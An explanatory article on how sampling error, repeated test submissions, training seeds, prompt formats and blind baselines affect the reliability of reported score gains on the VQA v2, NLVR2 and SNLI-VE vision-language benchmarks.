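One model can outscore another because it is better or because the test happened to contain more items that suit it. Luck can't explain LXMERT's gain of about 22 points on NLVR2, but the 0.02-point difference between Florence and SimVLM on VQA v2 is far too small to show which model is better. Many published gains are between half a point and two points, and whether luck can explain them depends on the test set and on how many versions of a model the researchers tried before publishing a score.

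### The error in a single score

A test set is a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, and another sample of the same size would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates this sampling error for language model tests, and the same arithmetic applies to vision-language models.

Suppose a model would answer a share p of the whole pool correctly. A single random item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average over n independent items has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error:

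standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p.

| Test set | Items | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 test-dev | 107,394 | 70% | 0.14 | ±0.27 |
| VQA v2 test-dev | 107,394 | 80% | 0.12 | ±0.24 |
| SNLI-VE test | 17,901 | 80% | 0.30 | ±0.59 |
| NLVR2 Test-P | 6,967 | 80% | 0.48 | ±0.94 |
| NLVR2 Test-P | 6,967 | 87% | 0.40 | ±0.79 |

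Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so test-dev, with 15 times as many items as Test-P, has about a quarter of the error. Test-standard should have a similar error to test-dev. It has about 113,000 questions if it and the two remaining parts of the VQA v2 test set split the other 340,000 about evenly.

The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, but VQA accuracy also gives credits of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. This makes the true error a little smaller. For any credit s between 0 and 1, s² is at most s, so the variance of the credits (the mean of s² minus p²) cannot exceed p − p², the value in the formula. Miller makes the same point about other scores with fractional credit.

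A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new test sets at random from the existing items, with repeats, and records how much the score varies. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, applied both methods to language models and found that they agree when the number of draws is large. The VQA Challenge organisers also used the bootstrap. For the 2018 results, Goyal and Agrawal tested the differences between entries with 5,000 draws at 95% confidence.

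### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models take the same test, combining the standard errors of their scores as if they were independent sets too strict a threshold for the gap between them. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores and leaves the gap much the same. For two NLVR2 models at about 83%, each score has a standard error of 0.45 points, so the combined error would be √(0.45² + 0.45²), or 0.64 points, and a gap would have to exceed 1.25 points to fall outside the 95% range.

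*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard one for comparing two models on the same items. The test ignores every item that both models got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number of items that only model A got right and c the number that only model B got right. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to count toward b or c, and the test statistic, (b − c)² / (b + c), exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time.

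When two models are tested on the same n items, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is approximately √(d / n), where d is the share of items on which exactly one of the models is right.

Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 12% of NLVR2's Test-P, or 836 items. The standard error of the gap between their accuracies is then 0.41 points. If the better model leads by 0.6 points, it wins 439 of these items and loses 397, which gives a McNemar statistic of 2.1. Equally accurate models would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A lead of 1.0 point means 453 wins and 383 losses, which gives a statistic of 5.9, and equally accurate models would produce a gap at least that large less than 2% of the time. A lead must exceed about 0.8 points to be significant at the 5% level.

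The 12% is an estimate, because two published accuracies do not determine d. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image-recognition models on ImageNet. For a pair of models, one was right and the other wrong on 15% of the items on average, about two-fifths of the 38% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors. Two NLVR2 models at 83% accuracy with independent errors would differ in this way on 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or 28%, of the items, and two-fifths of that is 11%.

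The results of Card and colleagues imply about the same ratio for text models. Models with similar training data and designs tend to fail on the same items, but a new kind of model may differ from its predecessors on many more items.

| Test set | Smallest significant gap if models differ on 8% of items | On 12% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 test-dev | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| SNLI-VE test | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
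| NLVR2 Test-P | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1.05 |

(For VQA v2, d is the share of questions on which the two models earn different credit. The values are slightly too high, for the same reason as before.)

By this standard, a gain of half a point on VQA v2 is well outside sampling error, at more than three standard errors even if the models differ on a fifth of the questions. SOHO's gain of 0.56 points over the best earlier result in its comparison also clearly exceeds sampling error. The same margin on NLVR2 would not. BRIDGE led the next best model by 0.37 points on the development split and trailed ALBEF by 0.27 on Test-P, and neither gap is evidence that one model is better. The 0.6 points that BLIP gained with nine times as much pretraining data are also within sampling error if both scores are for Test-P, but ALBEF's gain of 2.64 points from extra data exceeds it.

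Anyone with the outputs of two models can run the exact test on SNLI-VE and NLVR2's Test-P, because the labels are public. Only the organisers can run it on VQA v2, so readers have to rely on estimates like these for that benchmark.

Tests of this kind can find few significant differences among a leaderboard's top entries. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) compared the leader of a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, with each of the other top ten entries on 8,400 fresh items, somewhat more than Test-P has. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

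A gap that fails the significance test may still be real. Card and colleagues focus on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and use the usual target of 80%. Reaching 80% power takes a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors. At 12% disagreement, that is 1.2 points on NLVR2, 0.7 on SNLI-VE and 0.3 on VQA v2. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest reliably detectable gain at 0.67 points for a language test with 9,796 items and 0.11 for one with 390,965.

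Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. A method that truly improves NLVR2 accuracy by 0.5 points has only about a 22% chance of producing a significant result, and it does so only when luck raises the measured gain above 0.8 points. If only such results were published, the literature would overstate the typical improvement by more than half.

### Items that share a photo or a sentence

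The formulas so far assume independent items, and none of the three benchmarks has them, since one hard photo or sentence can cause several errors at once. Miller's remedy is to add the products of the errors of every two items in the same group, or cluster, to the variance. When clusters are of equal size m and the scores within them have a correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of

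√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Miller measured the effect of clustering on real tests with one language-model family. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. For RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the ratio was only 1.10. RACE-H has smaller clusters and a lower correlation within them, about 0.1 compared with about 0.5 for DROP, if the formula is solved for r.

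SNLI-VE has about 18 sentences per photo. If a model's results on sentences about the same photo had a correlation of even 0.05, the standard error of an 80% score would rise from 0.30 to 0.41 points. A correlation of 0.1 would raise it to 0.49, as much as on NLVR2, which has far fewer items. If the model always got the sentences about a photo either all right or all wrong, the test would amount to 1,000 independent items and the standard error would be 1.3 points.

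The same correction applies to the gap between two models. If they disagree on 12% of examples, and the correlation in where one beats the other is 0.1, the smallest significant gap on SNLI-VE rises from 0.51 to 0.83 points. A half-point gain on SNLI-VE is therefore doubtful, although the uncorrected calculation puts it about at the threshold.

NLVR2 repeats each sentence with about 3.5 photo pairs. A sentence with an unusual word or a hard count can be difficult every time, which would increase the standard error of accuracy by about 12% if results for the same sentence had a correlation of 0.1. The correlation could also be negative, because a model that leans towards "true" for a given sentence gets its true items right and its false items wrong, so the errors partly cancel. If consistency is higher than independent errors would produce at the same accuracy, that suggests right answers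 cluster by sentence and the first effect is stronger.

Clustering of questions by photo matters little on VQA v2, because test-dev has only about three questions per photo. If two models differed on 12% of the questions, and questions were spread evenly over photos, the smallest significant gap would rise only to about 0.35 points even if all questions about a photo counted as a single observation. A half-point gain would still be significant.

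### The submission rules for VQA v2

Sampling error describes a model tested once, but researchers usually test many versions, which is why the organisers of VQA limit submissions.

A team can upload results to test-dev ten times a day, but to test-standard only once a day and five times in all. These limits date from the 2016 challenge on the first dataset, and VQA (2017) kept them when VQA v2 came out. They apply to the whole team, so adding members doesn't give a group more attempts. A group also may not open several accounts for one project, unless it publishes two papers on unrelated methods.

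Papers should also compare their test-standard scores with earlier years' leaderboards. Test-dev has no public leaderboard, and the organisers use the hidden test-reserve scores as a further check.

During the 62 days that the 2021 challenge server was open, a team could upload results up to 620 times to test-dev but only five times to test-standard. A team can use test-dev to choose among versions of its model, then score the chosen version once on test-standard, whose questions played no part in the choice. Any luck that raised that version's test-dev score doesn't carry over, so the test-standard score is the one to trust when a paper gives both.

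A model fitted to test-dev should do worse on test-standard. UNITER and SimVLM scored 0.2 and 0.3 points higher there, so the published figures show no sign of overfitting to test-dev. However, the two sets contain different questions, and test-standard may be a little easier. A better check is whether the gap between a model's two scores is unusual compared with its competitors' gaps.

Comparisons between old and new scores need a further allowance because the correction to the scoring program moved scores by about 0.1 points, roughly one standard error of the gap between two models on test-dev. Unlike sampling error, this shift doesn't shrink with more questions, and it can favour models scored either before or after the correction. The notice of the correction is on the 2021 challenge page but not the 2020 one, so the shift matters mostly for comparisons across those years. A lead of 0.2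 points over a model from 2019 is weaker evidence than the same lead over a model scored in the same month.

### Keeping the best of many equal models

If a team trains k equally good versions of a model and reports the highest test score, that score will be too high by an amount that follows from the paired calculation.

All versions take the same test, so part of the luck in each score is common to all of them and cannot help one overtake another. The gap between two equal versions has a variance of d / n, where n is the number of test examples and d is the share that only one of the two gets right. Each version contributes half of this variance, so its own luck has a standard error of √(d / 2n). The highest of k independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean for k = 5, 1.54 for 10, 2.04 for 30, 2.51 for 100 and about 3.1 for 620. Multiplying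 this figure by the standard error gives the expected inflation of the highest score, calculated here with d at 12%.

| Versions tried | VQA v2 test-dev | SNLI-VE test | NLVR2 Test-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 620 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

Versions of a single model are usually more alike than models from different teams, so the inflation within one project is probably smaller. At 6% disagreement, every value falls by about 30%. Even so, a team that picked the best of 30 settings on Test-P could gain around half a point without improving the model. Doing the same on test-dev would gain about a tenth of a point.

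The inflation also affects leaderboards, where the "versions" are different teams' models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse and prove that it shrinks with the square root of the number of test items when the leading models are equally good. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task programming test, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, a score they estimated was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. If the constant in their formula were the same on the vision-language benchmarks, the inflation would be about 0.24 points on Test-P and 0.06 on test-dev.

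Selective reporting is a bigger problem when nobody can count the attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points on the site's scale. VQA v2's limit of five uploads keeps the comparable gain on test-standard below a tenth of a percentage point.

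Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing training settings on the test data. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks. For each of 40 network designs, they took 30 random settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small language tasks.

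When every design in the comparison had this advantage, only two pairs of neighbours swapped places in the rankings, and the winner stayed the same on every benchmark. When only one design at a time had it, 18 of the 40 rose in the rankings. Readers therefore need to know whether two teams chose their models in the same way, which papers do not always report. Test-P and the SNLI-VE test set have public labels, so only convention stops a team from choosing models on them. Researchers did choose models on the test set of VQA-CP, a rearranged version of the VQA data.

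### Adaptive overfitting: the danger and the record

Picking the best of k finished models is a mild form of adaptive overfitting. Blum and Hardt show how much more someone can overfit by using each score to design the next submission. In their attack on a test with yes/no labels, a program submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. The kept lists are right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

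The inflation from this attack grows in proportion to √(k / n), while picking the best of k fixed lists gives inflation that grows only with √(log k / n). On a yes/no test the size of test-dev, the vote over 620 random lists would score about 51.7%, and the single best list about 50.5%. The gain does not carry over to new items. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack against 4,000 labels, the final answers did no better than chance on 8,000 held-out labels.

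Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This keeps an attacker from exploiting small chance gains, and the worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary research may work similarly. If researchers pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best, they extract little information from the test set.

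That explanation has limits. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the protection weakens quickly when a benchmark has several scores and people track the best result for every weighting of them. NLVR2 has only two scores, so this is a minor concern there.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analysed 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set while they work, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. The difference between the two scores directly measures overfitting, since a random split gives both parts the same kind of items.

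Across the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the average differences between the two scores were mostly within two points and about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, but they had very small test sets or other flaws, such as a non-random split. Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of entries in the four largest competitions, where overfitting should be worst. Two showed no clear deviation, and the other two deviated by about a point in opposite directions. One of the four received over 35,000 submissions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of competitions, also found that the two scores generally move in parallel.

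When two models make mostly the same errors, testing the second adds little chance of a high score by luck. Mania and colleagues calculated that, without accounting for similarity, 50,000 test images are enough to score about 257,000 models to within one point, with 95% confidence that all the scores are that accurate. Accounting for similarity raised the number of models about fourfold. Without that adjustment, the same calculation for 6,967 items at 80% accuracy covers only one model.

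*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2019 result that attacks like Blum and Hardt's do less damage when each item has many possible labels. VQA v2 has thousands of possible answers, SNLI-VE has three labels and NLVR2 has two.

Overfitting on VQA v2 is probably too small to matter for test-standard scores, given the hidden labels, the limit of five uploads and the more than 100,000 questions. This inference rests on those rules and on evidence from Kaggle, because Roelofs and colleagues did not study EvalAI, the platform that hosts the VQA server, and named it as an open question. Overfitting is a greater risk on NLVR2, because the Test-P labels are public and Test-P has fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest as a reasonable protection against adaptive overfitting. Test-U offers a check, because a model that benefited from choices made on Test-P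 should do worse there.

SNLI-VE's test set passes the 10,000-item mark, but its items are based on 1,000 photos, so it calls for caution. Roelofs and colleagues treated one of the five outlying competitions as having a very small test set because its roughly 4,000 test items were recorded from only seven people.

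## Repeated training runs

Retraining a model can show whether it would get the same score again, and whether a gain came from the new idea or from some other change. A significance test can't show either, because it compares two models that have already been trained.

Training is partly random because the program shuffles the examples and fills any new part of the network with random numbers. Both steps depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Researchers can train a model several times, changing only the seed, to measure how much its score varies by chance.

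### Five models in one framework

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (Bugliarello, Cotterell and colleagues, 2020) compared five vision-language models: ViLBERT, LXMERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. All five extend BERT, a text transformer, to images. VisualBERT, VL-BERT and UNITER are single-stream models, which process words and image regions together in one network. ViLBERT and LXMERT are dual-stream models, which process words and image regions in separate streams of layers that exchange information. ViLBERT's developers had found that two streams worked better than one, while UNITER's developers had claimed the opposite.

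The published scores could not settle the dispute because the teams had trained their models on different data. Their pretraining collections ranged from 3 million to 10 million image-text pairs, and some included VQA v2. The teams had also trained on different shares of VQA v2's validation questions.

Bugliarello and colleagues first used the official code for ViLBERT, LXMERT and VL-BERT to pretrain all three on the same 2.77 million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with accompanying text. The scores fell below the published ones, as expected with less data, and the gaps between the models narrowed. In the published results, LXMERT had been clearly the best at visual question answering, probably because its developers had used a lot of closely related data and included question answering in pretraining.

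The team then reimplemented all five models in one codebase, VOLTA, and trained them with the same inputs, pretraining tasks, number of passes through the data and fine-tuning procedure. The table also includes RefCOCO+, which tests whether a model can find the object a phrase describes.

| Model | Design | VQA v2 test-dev | NLVR2 Test-P (%) | RefCOCO+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | Dual-stream | 68.7 | 72.4 | 71.4 |
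| LXMERT | Dual-stream | 67.1 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| VL-BERT | Single-stream | 68.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| VisualBERT | Single-stream | 68.2 | 71.3 | 69.7 |
| UNITER | Single-stream | 68.8 | 72.9 | 71.9 |

The four models other than LXMERT are within 0.6 points of each other on VQA v2 and 1.6 on NLVR2. LXMERT's published scores were 72.5% on VQA v2 test-standard and 76% on NLVR2 Test-U, so under the new conditions it lost about five points on VQA v2 and seven on NLVR2, several times the differences among the other four.

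### Ten runs of each model

The table shows one run per model. Bugliarello and colleagues then pretrained each model ten times with different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained copy once per task. On several tasks, the same model's score varied by more than a point across the ten copies.

LXMERT varied most between runs, and the run in the table was its worst. On a test of finding the right caption for a photo, that run scored ten points below LXMERT's average, which a team that trained each model only once could not have known. LXMERT also seems to need more than the ten passes through the data that every model got, so its low scores are partly due to bad luck and partly due to too little training.

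In a second experiment, the team pretrained each model once and fine-tuned it ten times on NLVR2 and RefCOCO+. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer, which turns the network's output into an answer. The standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, but a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more.

Random variation in which items are in the test set is enough to explain a spread of that size. At the 12% disagreement assumed earlier, equally good versions of a model would have scores with a standard deviation of 0.29 points on Test-P, and the best and worst of ten would typically differ by 0.9 points.

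With ten pretraining runs per model, the team could also test whether one-stream and two-stream models performed differently. They left out LXMERT because it had trained poorly. At a strict threshold (p < 0.005, corrected for the number of tests), the two designs differed only at finding captions for photos. The uncorrected p-values were 0.0017 for VQA v2 and 0.0065 for NLVR2, and both would be significant at the usual 5% threshold, corrected for five tests. The finding that the designs are equally good therefore depends partly on the threshold.

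When the team compared individual models instead of the two groups, they found significant differences on every task. In the controlled setup, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER differ only in their embedding layer, which turns words and image regions into lists of numbers for the transformer. VisualBERT's embedding layer leaves out each region's position, and VisualBERT scored 2.2 points below UNITER on RefCOCO+, where position matters a great deal. UNITER's developers had credited its success mainly to its pretraining tasks, but all the models in this experiment were pretrained on the same tasks.

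The team also swapped the embedding layers of ViLBERT and UNITER and trained each hybrid once. The swap mattered most for finding objects and for matching photos with captions, and neither layer was consistently better. Using a single run per hybrid is the weakness the team warns about, but the comparison of the three single-stream models is based on ten runs.

Bugliarello and colleagues advise against claiming a state-of-the-art result from a single run. They recommend that developers pretrain new models on similar data and report the variation across fine-tuning runs alongside the best score. Repeating only the fine-tuning is a compromise, because pretraining is expensive. They estimated that pretraining one model ten times and testing it on four tasks would cost about $6,000 on rented machines. All five models were fairly small and used the same frozen object detector, so the amount of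 variation may differ for larger models or for models that also train their image encoder.

### The reversed gain on SNLI-VE

Xie and colleagues based their model EVE on Up-Down, the winner of the 2017 VQA Challenge, and added self-attention, which relates words to other words and image regions to other regions. They compared EVE with their own two versions of Up-Down. One used a regular grid of image features and scored 70.30% on the SNLI-VE test set, and the other used ten detected regions and scored 68.90%. EVE scored 71.16% with the grid and 70.47% with regions.

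Do, Camburu and colleagues wanted to use EVE to study SNLI-VE's labels, but its code was not available. In *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), they instead ran the original Up-Down architecture from a public GitHub implementation, with the training settings that Xie and colleagues had published. The older model scored 73.02% on the same test set, 1.86 points above EVE and 4.12 points above the Up-Down version with detected regions that Xie and colleagues had trained.

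EVE's 2.26-point lead over that version is far larger than the sampling error on SNLI-VE, even with a generous allowance for sentences that share a photo. A significance test would have correctly shown that the two trained models differed, but the difference was no evidence that the older design was worse.

The two studies differed in several details. Xie and colleagues took their regions from a different object detector. They also kept the training checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its weakest label, whereas Do and colleagues kept the one with the highest overall validation accuracy. The number of regions is a less likely cause, because Xie and colleagues had tried more than ten without a significant improvement. Neither study isolated the cause.

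EVE might also have gained from the other team's setup, so the result does not show that its self-attention is useless. Testing whether self-attention helps would require training both designs over several seeds, with the same detector and the same rule for choosing the checkpoint.

Do and colleagues also trained Up-Down a second time, using corrected validation labels to choose the checkpoint. On their corrected test set, the second model scored 72.52% and the first 73.18%. A variant that also learned to write explanations scored 73%, and they left open whether its 0.48-point lead over the second model was significant. That lead is smaller than the 0.66-point gap between the two models without explanations.

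### Seeds on VQA v2

Scores on VQA v2 usually vary little between seeds. In *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a method for reducing language priors with five seeds on each of two base networks. One version averaged 60.76 with a spread of ±0.10, and the other averaged 62.62 with a spread of ±0.01. The paper's main table lists 61.25 for the first version, which is about half a point above its five-seed average and well outside that spread.

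In *DLWM*, Huang and Shan (2026) reported ±0.15 on VQA v2 across three seeds, both for their method and for the models they compared it with. They trained only 126 million new parameters on top of a frozen model with 7 billion, so the seed can change the result only slightly.

In the broadest study, *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (2025), Nikitha SR trained models five times per configuration and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The models were LLaVA-1.5, an open general model with 7 billion parameters, and four sizes of InternVL2.5. For InternVL2.5, SR repeated only the last stage of training, once with five different seeds and once with the same seed all five times. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because graphics processors do not always do the same sums in the same order.

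| Model on VQA v2 test-dev | Five seeds: mean | Standard deviation | Same seed five times: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 79.16 | 0.04 | 78.29 | 0.14 |
| InternVL2.5 1B | 48.93 | 0.06 | 49.02 | 0.02 |
| InternVL2.5 2B | 49.77 | 0.07 | 49.85 | 0.07 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 50.73 | 0.06 | 50.74 | 0.07 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 50.59 | 0.07 | 50.60 | 0.05 |

VQA v2 had the smallest variation of all the benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5. Most of the others had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. The variation was much larger on small tests, at 4.22 points on 76 questions about object positions. On MM-Vet, which has 217 questions, it ranged from 0.63 to 3.09 points depending on the model. SR notes that papers often credit a new design with gains of 0.5 to 1 point, which on some of these benchmarks is no more than the variation between identical runs. NLVR2 and SNLI-VE were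 not among the 14 benchmarks.

LLaVA-1.5's two averages on VQA v2 differ by 0.87 points, six times the larger standard deviation. The second batch also scored lower on most other benchmarks, including by three points on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photos. SR does not explain this. Five different seeds gave almost identical results, so an unrecorded difference in the setup is a more plausible cause than an unlucky seed. If the two batches had tested different methods, the gap would have looked like a solid gain for one of them.

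InternVL2.5's VQA accuracy was near 50 at every size, against 79 for LLaVA-1.5, although it did better than LLaVA-1.5 on most of the other tests. This could be because its answers don't match the wording the scoring program expects, in which case repeated runs would have the same problem.

A small spread can also understate the variation between runs if the seeds change only part of the training setup. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports that the seeds for its three runs changed the starting weights but not the order of the training examples, so it treats the spread as a lower bound.

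### Why data and settings matter more than seeds

Fine-tuning runs with different seeds start from the same pretrained network and use the same training examples and objective. The resulting models answer some questions differently, but switching from one run to another corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong.

Suppose two runs with different seeds give different answers to 6% of the questions in VQA v2's test-dev, or about 6,400 questions. If each difference is equally likely to favour either run, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √6,400, or 80 questions, which is less than 0.1 points. Now suppose a better object detector changes the same number of answers, but 60% of the changes are improvements. The net gain is a fifth of 6%, or 1.2 points. A change of data or settings can thus affect the score much more than a change of seed without changing more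 answers, because its effects tend to go in one direction.

A new pretraining seed changes the order of much more data, and the starting values of more of the network, than a new fine-tuning seed does, so differences between runs have longer to build up. The spread across fine-tuning seeds therefore understates how much a score would vary if the developers repeated the whole project.

EVE's lead could be large and still misleading, because a team normally puts more effort into its own model than into the older one it compares it with. Training with several seeds shows how much scores vary by chance, but a poorly tuned competitor will get similar low scores on all five seeds. A fair comparison also requires equal data, settings and tuning effort.

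### Prompts and answer formats

Researchers usually test general models on these benchmarks without fine-tuning, so the wording of the prompt becomes another setting. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks with 48 prompt formats. The formats differed only in details such as "A." or "(a)" before an option, and commas or line breaks between options. The team rotated the order of the options to rule out its influence and switched off random sampling.

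In the worst case the team found, LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest to first on the A-OKVQA benchmark when the format changed, a difference of almost 50 points. On V\*Bench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored between 72.65% and 81.71% depending on the format, and beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 formats. GPT-5.2-mini, a newer commercial model, ranged from 67.61% to 71.81%.

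Part of the cause is how models split text into units before processing it. Some split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A never appears on its own, even though the model must answer with that letter. Several models did much worse with such formats. Gemma-3 always keeps the letter separate, and its accuracy varied least.

Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models on questions about points marked in an image. Changing the colour, size, shape or label position of the markers moved accuracy by up to 21% and changed the models' rankings. MME, a conventional benchmark without markers, was much less sensitive to the changes that could also be made there, such as image compression. VQA v2, NLVR2 and SNLI-VE have no markers either, so they are probably closer to MME in this respect.

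On VQA v2, the format problem is mostly that answers are scored by exact match, which *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) also criticises. On SNLI-VE, changing the order of the labels in the prompt moved Llama 3.2's accuracy by about three points. Fine-tuned models largely avoid these effects because they train and test in one format, so the risk is mainly in comparisons that include a prompted model.

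### Repeating both sides of a comparison

A fair comparison repeats training for the old method as well as the new one. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained an existing method and its own with the same three seeds, starting model, data and number of updates. Its method scored higher by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on the average of 14 benchmarks. The mean gain was 3.15 points (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 4.65).

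The interval is wide because three pairs of runs give little information about the spread. With the same spread, a mean gain below about 1.5 points would not have been significant. Detecting a true half-point gain with 80% power would take about 14 pairs. Few teams can run that many, so most half-point gains on these benchmarks have never been tested this way.

Repeated runs do not replace calculating sampling error. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran one model three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points, but it warns that such runs reuse the same test items and so leave out the larger source of uncertainty, the choice of items.

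If a gain persists across seeds, with equal data and equal tuning, the proposed idea very likely caused it. Repeated runs cannot show which ability produced the gain, because a model can learn a shortcut as reliably as it learns to recognise objects. For example, the hypothesis-only baseline on SNLI-VE, which does not use the image, would probably score about the same across runs.

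## Tests that remove the image or the text

A blind baseline is a model that researchers train and test in the normal way, but with only the image or only the text. On VQA v2, it might get the questions without the photos. If it scores higher than a program that always gives the same answer, the extra points come from regularities in the input it received.

Goyal and colleagues (VQA v2), Suhr and colleagues (NLVR2), and Xie and colleagues (SNLI-VE) all report blind baselines, which are given no image, in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. The last column gives each paper's best score.

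| Test set | Same answer every time | Text only | Images only | Best model with both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 test-standard | 25.98 | 44.26 | – | 62.27 |
| NLVR2 Test-P | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 54.8 |
| SNLI-VE test | 33.4 | 66.7 | – | 71.2 |

### How much a model can guess

On VQA v2, the question-only model scored about halfway between a program that always answers "yes" and MCB, the best model in the comparison. MCB differs from the question-only model in many ways, including a stronger image-recognition network. Goyal and colleagues also tested a model that receives the photo but otherwise has nearly the same design as the question-only model, which makes the photo's contribution easier to isolate.

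| Model | Other | Number | Yes/no | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1.17 | 0.36 | 61.20 | 25.98 |
| Question only | 27.37 | 31.55 | 67.01 | 44.26 |
| Similar design, with photo | 41.83 | 35.18 | 73.46 | 54.22 |
| MCB | 53.36 | 38.28 | 78.82 | 62.27 |

Adding the photo to this design raised its score by 14 points on "other" questions, but by less than 4 on questions whose answer is a number. Even MCB beat the question-only model by only 7 points on number questions. In 2017, a model could therefore get most of the score that other models got on counting questions without seeing the photo or counting anything in it.

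A blind score measures how much of a test a model can guess with the image or the text removed, but a model given both inputs may not be guessing on those items. EVE, the best model in the SNLI-VE paper, beat the hypothesis-only baseline by 4.5 points, though the photos may have helped it on more than 4.5% of the items. EVE may use the photo to answer many items that the blind model answers from the wording. Given the two total scores, the items that EVE gets right and the blind model gets wrong could also make up anywhere from 4.5% to 33.3% of the test.

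On NLVR2, the text-only model has exactly the same accuracy and consistency as a program that always answers "true", because each sentence appears with both labels. The image-only score of 51.9% is weaker evidence that the photos alone don't reveal the label. That model reached 60.1% on its training items, so it learned something about particular photo pairs, but this did not carry over to new ones. A similar network given both inputs reached 94.3% in training but only 52.4% on Test-P, where people scored 96.3%. A network that generalizes this poorly on the full task could easily miss a clue in the photos too.

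### Balanced and unbalanced versions of VQA

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much earlier models had gained from guessing on the first VQA dataset. They trained the same models on either the original or the balanced data and tested them on validation questions from one or the other. One of the balanced training sets was about the size of the original, which separates the effect of balance from that of more data.

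| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB | MCB, yes/no | MCB, number | MCB, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.21 | 60.36 | 81.20 | 34.80 | 51.19 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.40 | 54.22 | 70.40 | 31.61 | 47.90 |
| Balanced, original size | Balanced | 41.47 | 56.08 | 74.89 | 34.69 | 47.43 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.01 | 59.14 | 77.37 | 36.66 | 51.23 |

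MCB lost 6.1 points when only the test data changed, and almost 11 on yes/no questions. Goyal and colleagues concluded that it had learned the language priors of the first dataset. The balanced test is also visually harder, because workers picked the new photos from close lookalikes, and that could account for some of the loss. But harder photos can't explain why the question-only model, which never receives them, lost 6.8 points. The balanced questions were therefore harder to guess, by about as much as MCB's score fell.

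Retraining MCB on the same amount of balanced data recovered 1.9 points, all from yes/no and number questions; it did slightly worse on the rest. Most of the recovery came from doubling the balanced data, which added another 3.1 points and brought accuracy to 59.14, close to the original 60.36.

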